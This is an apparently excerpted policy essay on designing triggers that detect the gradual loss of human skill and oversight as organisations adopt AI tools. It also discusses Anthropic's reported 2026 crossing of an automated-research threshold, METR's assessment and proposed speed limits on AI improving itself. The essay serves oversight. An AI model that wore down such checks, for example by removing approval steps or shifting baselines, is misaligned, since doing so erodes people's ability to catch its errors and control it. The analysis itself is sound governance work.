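In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the company's filing for investors. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

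The acceleration was hard to judge even with good data. In August Anthropic had put it at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

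Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, detailed logging of its own AI development, more alignment testing and an outside review, but not to a pause. Even so, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. This is some evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. But people outside the company could not have relied on it to do so, and they cannot stop it from changing its mind.

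### Six designs for the skill index

The organisation with the skill index can choose its own triggers. The triggers differ in when a loss of one point a year would set them off and in who would have to respond.

| Design | Result if skill falls 1 point a year | Baseline, and who sets it | Who must act, and the first step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a drop of 8 points in a quarter | 12% chance of sounding in ten years, against 9% if skill is steady | The previous quarter, by default | The manager looks for a cause in that quarter | It hardly responds to slow decline |
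| Fixed floor of 95 | True skill reaches it after five years | Whoever relies on the staff's checks sets it, using a trial | The manager retests, then adds a second checker | Managers lower the floor |
| Drift chart | Signals after about three years | The first test, which an analyst fixes in advance | The analyst notifies the manager, who retests more staff | Someone updates the baseline |
| Review every three years | Finds a loss of 3 points | The first test, which the rule names | An outside reviewer reports, and managers must reply | It starts late, or compares only with the last review |
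| Cumulative budget of 5 points | Runs out after five years | The first test; the board sets the budget | Managers stop making changes until the board approves more | Managers underestimate the effect of each change |
| Regular exercise without AI | Shows whether staff can still do the job | The service people need during an outage, agreed with those people | The head of operations fixes whatever went wrong | Managers hold it on an easy day |

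The floor needs a rule to limit false alarms from noise. If a single reading below 95 triggered the alarm, it would have an even chance of going off within three years of decline, but also a 22% chance of going off over ten years of steady skill. Requiring two such readings in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 0.15%, but a real decline then typically triggers the alarm in its fifth year. The floor therefore works well as a backstop to the drift chart, which gives earlier but less certain evidence.

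A review that compares two single readings has the same problem. The difference between them has 2.83 points of noise, so a true loss of 3 points would look like no loss about one time in seven. Averaging four quarterly readings at each end would halve the noise.

### A budget for change

A cumulative budget limits how far an organisation may move from its starting point before someone else has to approve going further. Suppose the budget allows a loss of five points of unassisted skill. Managers cancel a practice session, estimate that this will lower skill by one point, and subtract that point from the budget. The next year they let the AI write first drafts and subtract another. Once they have used all five points, they need the board's approval for any further change, however small.

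This design targets causes, so it can stop a change before the index falls. Its weakness is that the people who want a change usually estimate the loss it will cause. If they estimate half a point for each change that really causes a loss of one, the budget lasts ten years and staff lose ten points. The organisation could correct this every year by replacing the estimates with the loss measured since the first test.

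Human control has no good index, so a budget for changes may be more useful. A company could count each approval step it removes for its AI agents and require a fresh decision from someone outside the team after every fifth removal. The count would be crude because steps differ in importance, but the company would at least notice when it had removed five.

### A working day without the tool

An exercise tests more than individual skill. Staff might each score well on their own but find that nobody remembers where the paper forms are, or that only one colleague can still do a certain check. The exercise can also include cases with known mistakes.

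These exercises need not reduce output much. If the tool makes staff 30% more productive and they work without it on one day in sixty, the organisation loses about 0.4% of its output. Hospitals could use simulations instead. Managers may be tempted to announce the date well in advance and schedule extra people, but the exercise would then test how well they can prepare for it, rather than how well staff ordinarily work without the tool.

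An organisation that can afford only one of these designs should probably choose the drift chart if it has an index like this one, and the exercise if it does not. Setting a threshold for trust is harder, because no level of trust is known to be enough, so any floor would be arbitrary, and no single employer or ministry is responsible for it. A scheduled review by a national statistics office might be the most that is practical at first, with a duty to commission better comparisons if trust keeps falling.

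### False alarms and graduated responses

A false alarm takes time to investigate and can damage a useful tool's reputation. How common false alarms are depends on the alarm's design. Suppose one organisation in ten is losing a point a year and the others are steady. If they all used the 8-point alarm for four years, only about 13% of the organisations where it sounded would be losing skill. With the drift chart, more than 80% of them would be.

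The cost also depends on what an alarm sets in motion. A rule that took the tool away at the first signal would be expensive when it was wrong, and managers would look for reasons to ignore it. A graduated response starts with something cheap and asks for better evidence before each more costly step:

1. When the drift chart signals, the manager retests a larger group within a month and checks for harmless causes, such as a new test format.
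2. If the retest confirms the loss, the organisation measures how many planted mistakes staff catch, and starts retraining.
3. If the index stays below 95 for two quarters, or staff miss too many mistakes, a second person checks a sample of the tool's work.
4. If neither measure improves within a year, the organisation stops using the tool for tasks where it relies on staff to catch errors.

Suppose the retest covers enough staff to halve the noise to 1 point, and a score below 98 counts as confirmation. True skill has typically fallen to 96.75 by the time the chart signals a real loss, so the retest would confirm about 89% of real losses and only about 2% of false alarms. The chart could still catch the real losses that the retest missed, provided it kept running from the original baseline.

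This ladder can fail at any step if people are allowed to investigate indefinitely. Mid Staffordshire spent months attributing its alerts to coding problems. Each step therefore needs a deadline and a default action that takes effect if nobody meets the deadline.

### Drift that people want

An investigation may find that the staff are losing skills they no longer need, and the managers can then let the decline continue. This is one advantage of a trigger that leads to an investigation before any restrictions. The managers should record what they accepted and why, and keep the first test result on the chart.

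Accepting a loss could become routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects AI companies to change or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. thezvi accepts that rules can sometimes loosen, but wants a much higher bar for changing one in response to a pending event. The organisation could adopt a version of this by letting managers lower the floor only at a scheduled review, and not while an alarm is open.

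### Who chooses the starting point

People can choose a baseline that favors their own side without lying. A manager who will be judged on the results has a reason to want a late baseline, set after some skill has already been lost, while staff who dislike the tool may prefer an early one from a year when scores happened to be high.

Anthropic's research threshold has a similar problem. Version 3.0 compared the pace of progress with that of 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 used the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The newer baseline comes closer to isolating AI's effect, but nobody can observe it, so more depends on the company's judgement. According to Zinner, the current policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained pace the company saw before AI contributed much.

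Using two baselines would also ease the political problem. The organisation could report how much skill has been lost since its first test and how far current skill falls short of what the job requires. It could have someone with no stake in the tool set both baselines.

### Acting without proof of harm

Some advocates of resilience will object that a trigger that can be met before harm occurs amounts to precaution. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary" and in need of stronger justification. Such an intervention restricts activity because of harm that is expected but not shown, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of what criminals would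 do with it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

A duty to test staff and investigate any decline does much better on all three. The organisation has measured the decline, even if nobody has yet shown that it hurts anyone. The duty falls on the employer whose own practices may be causing the decline, and a legislature could create it through ordinary legislation. It doesn't require anyone to stop using AI when the chart signals a decline. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want governments to build early warning systems, which would be of little use if nobody had to investigate the warnings.

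Their objection applies more strongly to the last step of the ladder, which does restrict the tool. They reasonably ask people who propose restrictions to state the limits of what they want, because otherwise the demands may keep growing. A law on slow harms should state the strongest measure it allows and the evidence each step requires, so that a duty to investigate cannot become a power to ban without anyone noticing.

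Investigating first is also too slow for some dangers. If faster AI research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the situation may have changed before an investigation is finished. Anthropic's policy allows for this by letting the company act on what it expects as well as what it observes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he rejects a halt to development. Those limits would be precautionary, and they need a stronger justification than a duty to retest does. An employer whose staff's test scores fall by a point a year has time to find the cause before restricting anything, as long as someone is required to investigate.
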